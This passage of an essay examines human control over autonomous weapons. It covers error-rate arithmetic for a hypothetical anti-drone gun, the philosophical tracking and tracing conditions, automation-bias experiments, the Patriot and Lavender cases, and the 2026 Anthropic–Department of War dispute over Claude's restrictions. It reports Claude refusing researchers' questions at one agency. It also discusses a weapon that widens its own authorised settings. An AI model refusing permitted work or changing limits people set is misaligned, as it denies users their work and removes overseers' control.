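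Developers therefore choose measurable features that usually accompany hostility. A harmless aircraft may have all of them, and a hostile one may lack them, for instance if it transmits a false identification signal. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. If the airfield gun fired only at drones heading straight for the runway, it would spare more passing aircraft but miss an attacker that circled first.

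Some target profiles are much better substitutes than others. The Phalanx profile is fairly safe on the open sea, but on land "a person carrying a rifle" would also fit a farmer, a police officer or a soldier about to surrender.

With machine learning, even the developers may not know which features the software relies on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. A drone detector trained mainly on footage from one battlefield could have the same defect and still pass every test that used similar footage.

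### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats had used for some years without agreeing on its meaning. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons to act otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon, along with its crew and software, as part of such a process, and derived two necessary conditions for control.

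They call one condition tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The condition covers what the system would do in other situations as well as what it did in this one. The gun would have to hold fire if a drone over the airfield were harmless, engage it if it were hostile, and stop firing if a ceasefire removed the commander's reason to shoot. The gun cannot detect a ceasefire, but an operator with a radio and a switch can hear of it and stop the firing, so the human-machine system may meet the condition where the gun alone would fail.

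The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. An engineer's knowledge and an officer's duty therefore don't meet the condition when they are split between the two people. The two philosophers describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, and neither group satisfies the condition.

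A person can be responsible for an attack without being present when it happens. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible for the crash, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, the commander who set the gun's area hours earlier, or the engineer who designed its profile, can be responsible for the outcome.

Now suppose a medical drone flies to the airfield at night with blood for a wounded pilot. Its identification transmitter has failed. It matches the profile in size, height and speed, it is within 3 kilometres of the runway, and the gun has not used up its two attacks. The gun destroys the drone, and the pilot, one of the people the gun was there to protect, dies even though every setting worked as its author intended.

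The gun responded to the missing signal, but the commander cared about whether the drone was hostile. That is a failure of tracking, though a single failure does not prove that the whole system falls short. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system responds correctly every time and that someone must set a reasonable threshold, but they do not say what it should be. The profile may be acceptable if transmitters almost never fail, but not if they fail every week.

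Tracing responsibility depends on what people knew beforehand. If the engineer had warned that the gun would attack any silent drone, and the commander had read the warning and accepted the risk, the pilot's death can be traced to the commander's decision. If the commander believed the gun could recognise medical drones, and the engineer assumed he knew it could not, the death cannot be traced to anyone who understood both the weapon and their own responsibility for it. The gun would behave the same way in both cases, so an investigator could not tell which had occurred from the settings or the firing log alone.

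The conditions have limits as a working standard. They require a system to follow human reasons but do not specify whose. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, as the two philosophers acknowledge, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. Control in this sense allows the crime to be attributed to someone but does not make it less likely. The conditions have also not become an agreed definition. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of the field, still found no universally accepted meaning for the term. The conditions are most useful as questions to ask before a weapon enters service, when a team can still change the profile or the training.

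### What a limit achieves and what it costs

Since no profile fully captures hostility, commanders also restrict where, when and how often the system may act on a profile. These limits reduce how often the gun can misidentify a target, but they do not make it better at recognising targets.

Suppose forty harmless aircraft cross the airfield gun's area each night, and the gun wrongly attacks one in 2,000. Over 100 nights there would be 4,000 crossings and, on average, two wrong attacks. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^4,000, or about 86 percent. A commander told only that the gun errs once in 2,000 crossings would probably not guess that a wrong attack was so likely.

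| Setting over 100 nights | Harmless crossings | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full area, every night | 4,000 | 2 | 86% |
| Smaller area, 5 crossings a night | 500 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Full area, only on 10 nights with warning of an attack | 400 | 0.2 | 18% |

The percentages are valid only if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one crossing does not change the chance of a mistake at the next. Real errors often cluster, for example when fog degrades the sensor for a whole night or the same delivery drone returns by the same route. If wrong attacks always came in bursts of four, the expected number over 100 nights would still be 2, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 39 percent. Wrong attacks would occur on fewer nights, with more of them on each. The limit of two attacks before a reset would cut such a burst from four to two.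 It would not prevent the first wrong attack, and in a real raid the gun could not fire at a third drone until it was reset.

The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays the same in the smaller area. It might be higher there, because aircraft near a runway fly low and head towards it, as an attacker would. If the gun wrongly attacked one in 500 of them, it would make one wrong attack on average in the smaller area, with a 63 percent chance of at least one. It is also uncertain whether tests can establish any of these rates.

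The smaller area gives less protection. If the commander moves the boundary in from 3 kilometres to 1, a drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 33 seconds instead of 100 to get from the boundary to the runway, which may leave time for only one burst of fire. A fuel store 2 kilometres out is no longer covered. Limiting operation to nights with a warning works only if the warnings are right.

The choice between the larger and smaller area depends on how often the enemy attacks and what the government most wants to avoid. If no hostile drone comes in 100 nights, the larger area can be expected to cause two wrong attacks and brings no benefit. If raids come weekly, the smaller area may lead to the loss of aircraft and lives. Besides the error rate, the commander needs to know how the government ranks these harms, and that ranking tends to be left out when the political aim is turned into an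 order to protect the airfield.

He may also be able to change the surroundings instead of the gun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The airfield could similarly ask civilian pilots to fly around it at night. If that reduced the crossings from forty to five, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall to 0.25 with no loss of range. The burden would fall on the pilots who had to make the detour.

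### Systems that change their own settings

All these figures are for settings that a person chose. Suppose the gun can adjust its own area to destroy more drones, and one night it switches from the smaller area back to the larger one. If it stays there, the chance of a wrong attack over the next 100 nights rises from 22 to 86 percent, although nobody has accepted the higher risk.

Such a change undermines both of the philosophers' conditions. The commander may have drawn the boundary to exclude a village, but the software has only the coordinates, and the boundary looks like an obstacle to success in its records of past engagements. Once the software moves the boundary, the gun no longer responds to the commander's reason for drawing it. The change also weakens tracing, because the people who studied the gun understood how it behaved with the old settings. If the software has also retrained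 its target profile, their test results may no longer apply.

Whoever decided to let the gun adjust itself may deserve blame for that decision. But allowing changes in general doesn't mean understanding a particular change. The ban on such changes in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS explicitly covered those made through real-time machine learning.

The objection does not apply to every adjustment. A radar that raises its sensitivity in rain, within a range that engineers have tested and the commander has approved, is still using authorised settings. Militaries also have a reason to let systems go further, because an enemy who finds a gap in the profile can exploit it until the profile changes. One compromise is for the software to propose a change and wait for a person to approve it. This preserves the link if that person has time to find out what the change would do, but the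 wait gives the enemy back some of the advantage that adaptation was meant to remove.

### Who may set the purposes

In a democracy, the elected government decides what armed force is for, within limits set by law and the legislature. Commanders narrow those purposes for each operation. Developers have no such mandate, but their choices affect how force is used. An engineer who sets the gun's minimum target speed at 15 metres a second has decided which light aircraft are at risk. A ministry can address this by having its own officers approve each default setting, provided the supplier discloses them.

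Suppliers may also restrict use through their contracts. Anthropic and the US Department of War disputed such restrictions on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up every restriction except those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's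 products, and the formal supply-chain-risk designations followed on 3 March.

Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and said the company had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose and values, an objection that would still apply if a later model proved reliable.

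The department argued that the law and accountable officials should determine how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time to request an exception. Having to make such a call during combat could get people killed. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the department, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

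The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who could rule them out. The assurance was weaker than a contractual ban, because a spokesman's statement does not bind the department and the department's own directive permits autonomous weapons.

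The court also found that the company's usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically, see how the department used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Unlike the airfield gun's boundary, which physically prevents a shot, a contractual limit works only if the customer chooses to obey it or a court can force the customer to.

Developers can also set a limit by training a model to refuse certain tasks, and this gave the department a stronger argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two judges at the appeal hearing pointed to the unpredictability of AI models. Commanders cannot plan around refusals they can't predict, and tracing fails for much the same reason as with an unexplained target profile. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted in reply that the department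 and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it. She found nothing in the record explaining why those tests would miss hidden biases.

The courts have reached different results because Hegseth used two statutes. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled against the designation made under the statute on sabotage by an "adversary". She held that Anthropic did not fit that definition, that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, and that it had denied the company a fair process beforehand. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority did not require hostile intent and accepted that Claude's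 training could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. The majority also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, whereas Lin had attributed the government's actions to Anthropic's public criticism.

The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

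On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force and lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

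Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that developers will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can get them excluded. The concern is reasonable, but a supplier's limits would be fragile even if the department punished no one for setting them. Nobody in the California case disputed that the department may choose its suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other companies had never raised the same concerns. The department can avoid a limit that only one supplier demands by buying from a competitor, whereas a limit in legislation applies to whichever product it buys.

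## Dividing decisions between people and the machine

Laws, orders and contracts narrow what a weapon may attack, but a person or the weapon must still decide on each attack within those limits. A person can approve every attack beforehand, watch the weapon attack by itself with the ability to stop it, or set limits in advance and leave it to act alone. Militaries describe the person in these three arrangements as in, on or off the loop. Wood (2026), a philosopher's study of control over autonomous weapons, defines the terms by the person's power. A person in the loop takes a direct part in the decision, a person on the loop keeps the ability to override it, and a person off the loop cannot guide or stop the weapon after launch.

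Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing. If the operator of the airfield gun must approve each shot and is looking elsewhere, the gun does not fire, and a hostile drone may reach the people on the airfield. If he only supervises, the same lapse lets the gun fire at whatever it has selected, which may be a passing aircraft. When the gun acts alone, it does not depend on an operator's attention, but nobody can correct a mistake the commander made at dusk.

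| Arrangement | Information needed | Time needed | Authority needed | Sign that control is a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Evidence about this target and its surroundings, from a source other than the software that proposed it | Enough to examine that evidence before the target escapes or strikes | To refuse without penalty | The person refuses far less often than the software errs |
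| A person supervises and can stop the system | What the system is about to attack, and a warning when conditions differ from those in its tests | More than the person needs to notice an error and react | To stop it at once, without asking a superior | The person misses most of the errors that trainers plant in exercises |
| People set limits and the system acts alone | Test results for these settings, and a sound forecast of who will be in the area | Enough for planning, and a mission short enough for the forecast to hold | To narrow the settings or decline to use the weapon | The commander accepts the default settings and cannot say what the weapon might wrongly attack |

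A commander can check some of these signs by counting how often operators reject the software's proposals. If the software is wrong in 10 of every 100 proposals and an operator rejects only one of the 100, he is catching at most one error in ten. A higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean he is catching more errors, because he might be rejecting correct proposals. To find out, a unit has to plant test cases with known answers among the real ones.

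People can keep control of a weapon even when they have little time to decide. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count a fighter pilot as having meaningful control even when he has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft he cannot see and relies entirely on sensors and computers. In their account, control requires an informed and conscious decision, enough information about the target, weapon and context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of a trained operator. Most of the pilot's control therefore depends on work that other people finished before he took off, and he cannot make up for badly tested sensors in the few seconds he has.

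Supervision is harder than it seems. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that operators lose attention during long quiet watches and are overloaded during busy ones, and that a screen that hides the software's uncertainty can make intervention "more symbolic than substantive". It argues that operators may have the least control of anyone involved, less than the designers who choose the training data or the commanders who set the area and targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept supervision for defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, but doubt that it will work for faster offensive weapons. They point to evidence that automation bias worsens when a person's only role is to override what the machine has already decided.

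Adding machines makes the problem worse. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers pilots who would oversee armed drones flying alongside them and might not keep up with the drones' output. The paper warns against one proposed remedy, enhancing the pilots' brains. A commander could instead limit how many drones one pilot supervises.

### What an operator adds at the airfield

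With its full area, the airfield gun makes two wrong attacks on average over 100 nights. Suppose an operator must approve each shot and catches 60 percent of the gun's errors. The average falls to 0.8, and the chance of at least one wrong attack falls from 86 to 55 percent.

The operator will also make mistakes. If one hostile drone comes each week, the gun will propose about 14 justified attacks over the same period, along with the two wrong ones. An operator who refuses one justified attack in ten lets 1.4 hostile drones through on average. He also gets little practice at finding errors, because only two of the 16 proposals are wrong. He could approve every one without looking and be right 88 percent of the time.

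The benefit can shrink or disappear if people become less careful. After a month of quiet nights, the operator might catch only 20 percent of errors, which raises the expected number of wrong attacks to 1.6. A commander who relies on the operator might also widen the area until twice as many harmless aircraft cross it. The gun would then propose four wrong attacks, and an operator who caught half of them would leave two, as many as with the original area and no operator.

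Other safeguards can also reduce the time available for approval. Suppose the operator needs 40 seconds to phone the control tower about an aircraft. If the radar first picks up drones at the boundary, he has 100 seconds with the full area but only 33 with the smaller one, too few for the call. The commander may then have to choose between a smaller area without an operator and a larger one with an operator. At the original error rate, the smaller area is better, with 0.25 expected wrong attacks against 0.8. If the gun's error rate is higher near the runway, at one in 500 crossings, the smaller area results in one wrong attack on average, and the larger area with an operator is slightly better.

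The 60 percent depends on the operator having information that the gun lacks. When the medical drone's transmitter fails, an operator who sees only the gun's display also sees no signal and will probably approve the shot, but an operator with a phone line to the hospital could find out what the drone is.

### What experiments have found

Most experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors have used civilians and simple tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants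 could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. If they are right, a ministry should be wary of short introductory courses. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to doubt their first answers.

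People can also defer to a machine on a task they perform fairly well. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as containing enemies and half civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

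Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and its physical presence made no difference to how often they followed it. The unmarked image stayed on the screen until they gave their first answer, but extra time was of little use when there was nothing to check. Those who reversed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to leave people uncertain and say it does not model real targeting procedures. The 58 percent is therefore a poor estimate for trained operators, but the result is a reason to give operators evidence of their own.

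Military training may help people resist wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all AI-advised trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

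Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser, whether human or AI, was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but an inflated test report can therefore mislead a well-trained crew.

The study does not establish that training caused the difference. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. However, the gap persisted when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI.

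They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and conclude that training did not cure undue distrust of machines. These figures look too high. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44 percent of rounds, which gives roughly 519 advised rounds, close to the 516 in the analysis. The paper describes a comparison limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment therefore probably overstates undue distrust, though such distrust does exist. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who overrode a correct identification in 1988.

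In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work in a command simulation for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, and 30 cadets moved towards it. The share who moved was nearly the same with the robot (49 percent) as with the human (48 percent). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again, and 16 of them returned to their original choice.

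The source of the advice seems to have influenced the cadets less than whether it was the last thing they had read. The study cannot fully separate the two effects, because every cadet received the recommendations in the same order and no group reconsidered without advice. Still, software that recommends an action could affect how an officer weighs civilian lives as well as what the officer believes about a target. Tossell and colleagues suggest showing the competing considerations side by side.

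None of these experiments tested whether people notice, without prompting, that a system is about to make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to notice (errors of omission). The evidence is therefore weakest for supervision, where the person's main job is to notice such mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. The system can fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval.

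On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars like the battery's. The battery's crew saw a track labelled as a missile coming towards them. They sent the coded query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and received no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. On 2 April the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot missile killed its pilot.

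The British inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without the aircrew knowing. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, which cut it off from the wider picture of the airspace, and its crew had trained mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software, and recommended giving operators more control. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that normally favoured the automatic settings.

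The crew that attacked the Tornado made a second check of the label, but that check failed at the same moment and seemed to confirm it, so automation bias is too simple an explanation. With a minute to act and an apparent missile heading for them, a careful crew might well have fired too. They had the authority to hold fire but lacked reliable information from outside their battery. Better communications and narrower criteria would probably have done more to protect the Tornado than an instruction to be sceptical.

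### Lavender and the seconds of review

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality concerns Lavender, the Israeli target-ranking software. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The outlets reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person the software had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

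The Israeli army denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the conditions set by law and by the army's own orders. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting in The Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders accepted. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of how long analysts spent on each name and what they looked at.

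The two explanations can both be partly true. A commander who accepts a list with a known error rate has already made the main decision, and may see little reason for a long review. What the review checks matters as much as how long it takes. If 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and ten of those 100 are women, checking that each target is a man removes the ten women and leaves 90 wrong names among 990. Spending longer on that check would not remove any more. To find the remaining errors, an analyst would have to ask whether each man is a fighter, and would need evidence other than the data that put him on the list.

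### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

In 2013 Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to be at the centre of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The phrase spread quickly, but people used it for two different demands. As Horowitz and Scharre explain, some regard it as a design principle that helps weapons comply with existing law, while others want a separate rule that could forbid a weapon even if it complied with that law.

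Amoroso and Tamburrini argue for such control in detail, based on three roles they think people must keep. A person must act as a safeguard when the weapon fails, must be someone who can be held criminally responsible, and must make the decision to take a life. They argue that the safeguard is needed because machines make different kinds of errors from people. In tests designed to trick them, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon with a better average record than a soldier could still make a disastrous mistake that any soldier would have caught.

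A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that fear, anger or fatigue leads people to make mistakes a machine would not, and that a person with a veto can cause harm as well as prevent it. The experiments support part of this reply, but they also suggest that the human safeguard works only when the person can check the target independently. The argument about taking a life does not depend on error rates. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the philosopher Susanne Burri, who finds nothing disrespectful in a robot that attacks a legitimate combatant. They answer that a decision to kill must take account of the value of the person's life as well as verify that the target is legitimate.

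They would require a high level of human control by default and allow exceptions only for particular weapons and uses that states have agreed on. A uniform ban on autonomy would prohibit Phalanx and Iron Dome, to which few people object, while a uniform rule that human control at the planning stage is enough would permit a Harpy to search for hours as civilians move around beneath it. Getting states to agree on exceptions would be difficult. They took three years to adopt a non-binding text by consensus, and if exceptions also needed consensus, one government could block an exception for a defensive system that the others considered harmless.

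Wood argues that control exercised before an attack can be enough. He compares a weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the temperature even though the device makes every adjustment, and he would still control it if a smarter model learned how warm he felt. If the room is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the person who set the thermostat has neglected a duty but has not lost control. In the same way, a weapon limited to certain targets, an area and a period can carry out the will of the person who launches it. Wood thinks that demands for control during the attack amount to disguised bans on autonomous weapons.

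One objection is that a battlefield may change more between morning and afternoon than an office does. Wood's best reply is that the commander should then choose a shorter mission or a smaller area, which is a way of exercising control. Artillery is a precedent, since a gunner cannot recall a shell but nobody says that he lacks control over it. The comparison with artillery holds for a munition that searches an empty stretch of sea for five minutes, but it is weak for one that circles a town for nine hours, because no planner can forecast who will be there. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, and a loose limit is easier to abuse than a duty to approve each attack.

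Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the word "control" is too narrow, and that insisting on control amounts to micromanaging machines and gives up much of their military value. They start from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In Australian doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, whereas control concerns the execution of orders.

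Mission command, however, depends on subordinates who understand why the commander wants something, and the airfield gun has only its profile and its settings. Hepworth and colleagues find that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. The commander they describe still sets constraints, assigns responsibilities and monitors progress, so the machine is not left unsupervised, but those constraints resemble the limits that Wood describes. Their proposal differs from Wood's if the software may also interpret the commander's purpose, and then someone has to show that it does so correctly.

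Another complaint is that the phrase means too little. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, says this has happened. Some people take the phrase to require a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises control by writing part of the targeting code. He also finds it too passive, since a military can install a kill switch that nobody ever touches. The expert group's drafts moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves just as much to interpretation. Wood attributes the change to a feeling among some states that the older phrase had become politicised.

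Amoroso and Tamburrini regard some vagueness in the term "meaningful human control" as useful, because it let governments with opposing views discuss the same problem. Law also relies on general terms such as "feasible" and "excessive", but courts and military lawyers make those terms more definite by applying them to cases. No binding rule yet exists under which anyone could do the same for meaningful human control. The best answer to the charge of vagueness is therefore to specify what a given weapon's operator must know and be able to do, as Horowitz and Scharre began to.

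Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", meaning that the user is present, attentive and deliberate. This is hardly more precise, and an investigator cannot observe attention directly. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which would be a problem for a Phalanx crew under missile attack. His suggestion that the weapon's interface could block approval until the user has checked other sources for civilians near the target is easier to test. The airfield commander could have the interface block approval until the operator has called the tower, plant false alarms on the screen, and count how many the operator catches with and without the call. The commander would also have to decide what the gun does when a drone is too close for the operator to finish the call.

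## Working out how much testing can prove

A commander who plants false alarms on an operator's screen and a ministry that fires a new missile at target drones are both drawing conclusions about future uses from a limited number of trials. For one configuration of use, a short formula gives the strength of that conclusion, provided the trials resemble the future uses. But there are too many configurations to test them all, and the conditions that make the formula valid tend not to hold in war.

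### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a harmless object with probability p each time it meets one, and that each meeting has no effect on the next. It gets one trial right with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to claim that the error rate is below p needs enough trials that a weapon with an error rate of p would rarely get through them all without a mistake. At the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, "rarely" means 5 percent of the time:

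(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1 in 2,000, n is about 5,990. For small error rates, n is approximately 3/p. The table converts the results into nights of live testing for the airfield's anti-drone gun, which encounters forty harmless aircraft a night.

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Error-free trials needed | Time at the airfield |
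|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 100 | 299 | 8 nights |
| Fewer than 1 error in 2,000 | 5,990 | 150 nights |
| Fewer than 1 error in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 20 years |
| Fewer than 1 error in 2,000 in each of 4,096 configurations | about 24.5 million | about 1,700 years |

The 95 percent is the chance that a gun that errs once in 2,000 crossings would fail this test. The chance that a gun which passes is good enough may be different, because it also depends on how good such guns tend to be.

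Even a gun that errs only once in 10,000 crossings, five times better than the claim requires, has a 45 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 5,990 and so failing the test. A tester can allow for this by planning from the start to run about 9,500 crossings, which support the same claim if they produce no more than one error. But if the supplier repairs the fault, the count goes back to zero because the earlier trials tested a different program.

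Simulation is the obvious way to get large numbers of trials, because a computer can replay 300,000 crossings far faster than aircraft can fly them. But the result applies only to the simulated crossings, which may differ from real ones. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a large collection of radar images of vehicles, notes that researchers usually simulate a partly hidden vehicle by blanking out part of its image, but that vehicles behind real obstacles look different on radar.

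### Testing every configuration, or every pair

A successful test of 5,990 crossings on dry nights with an experienced crew supports a claim only about those conditions. Suppose twelve conditions matter at the airfield and each can take two values, such as wet or dry, old or new software, and a working or broken link to the control tower. That makes 2^12, or 4,096, configurations. Testing each one 5,990 times takes the 24.5 million trials in the table. Real conditions often have more than two values. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe an industrial control system with 20 sensors, each with ten possible readings. Trying every combination would take 10^20 tests and billions of years.

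A tester could instead draw 5,990 trials at random from all the configurations, in proportion to how often each occurs. This would support a claim about the average error rate, but the average can hide a dangerous configuration. If the gun always failed in one configuration that came up once in 4,096 crossings, that would add only 0.00024 to its average error rate, less than half of 1 in 2,000, yet a unit posted somewhere with those conditions might face them every night. The random sample would also have a 23 percent chance of missing that configuration.

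Software engineers often test every pair of conditions instead of every combination. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols, where four of the eight possible combinations are enough to include every pair of values. The reduction grows with the number of conditions. For the airfield's twelve conditions, seven well-chosen configurations include every pair. Running 5,990 trials in each would take about 42,000 trials, or just under three years of nights.

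The shortcut works to the extent that faults need few conditions to appear. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures in early versions of a web browser and a web server, and that no failure needed more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairwise testing could find between 50 and 97 percent of faults, depending on the study.

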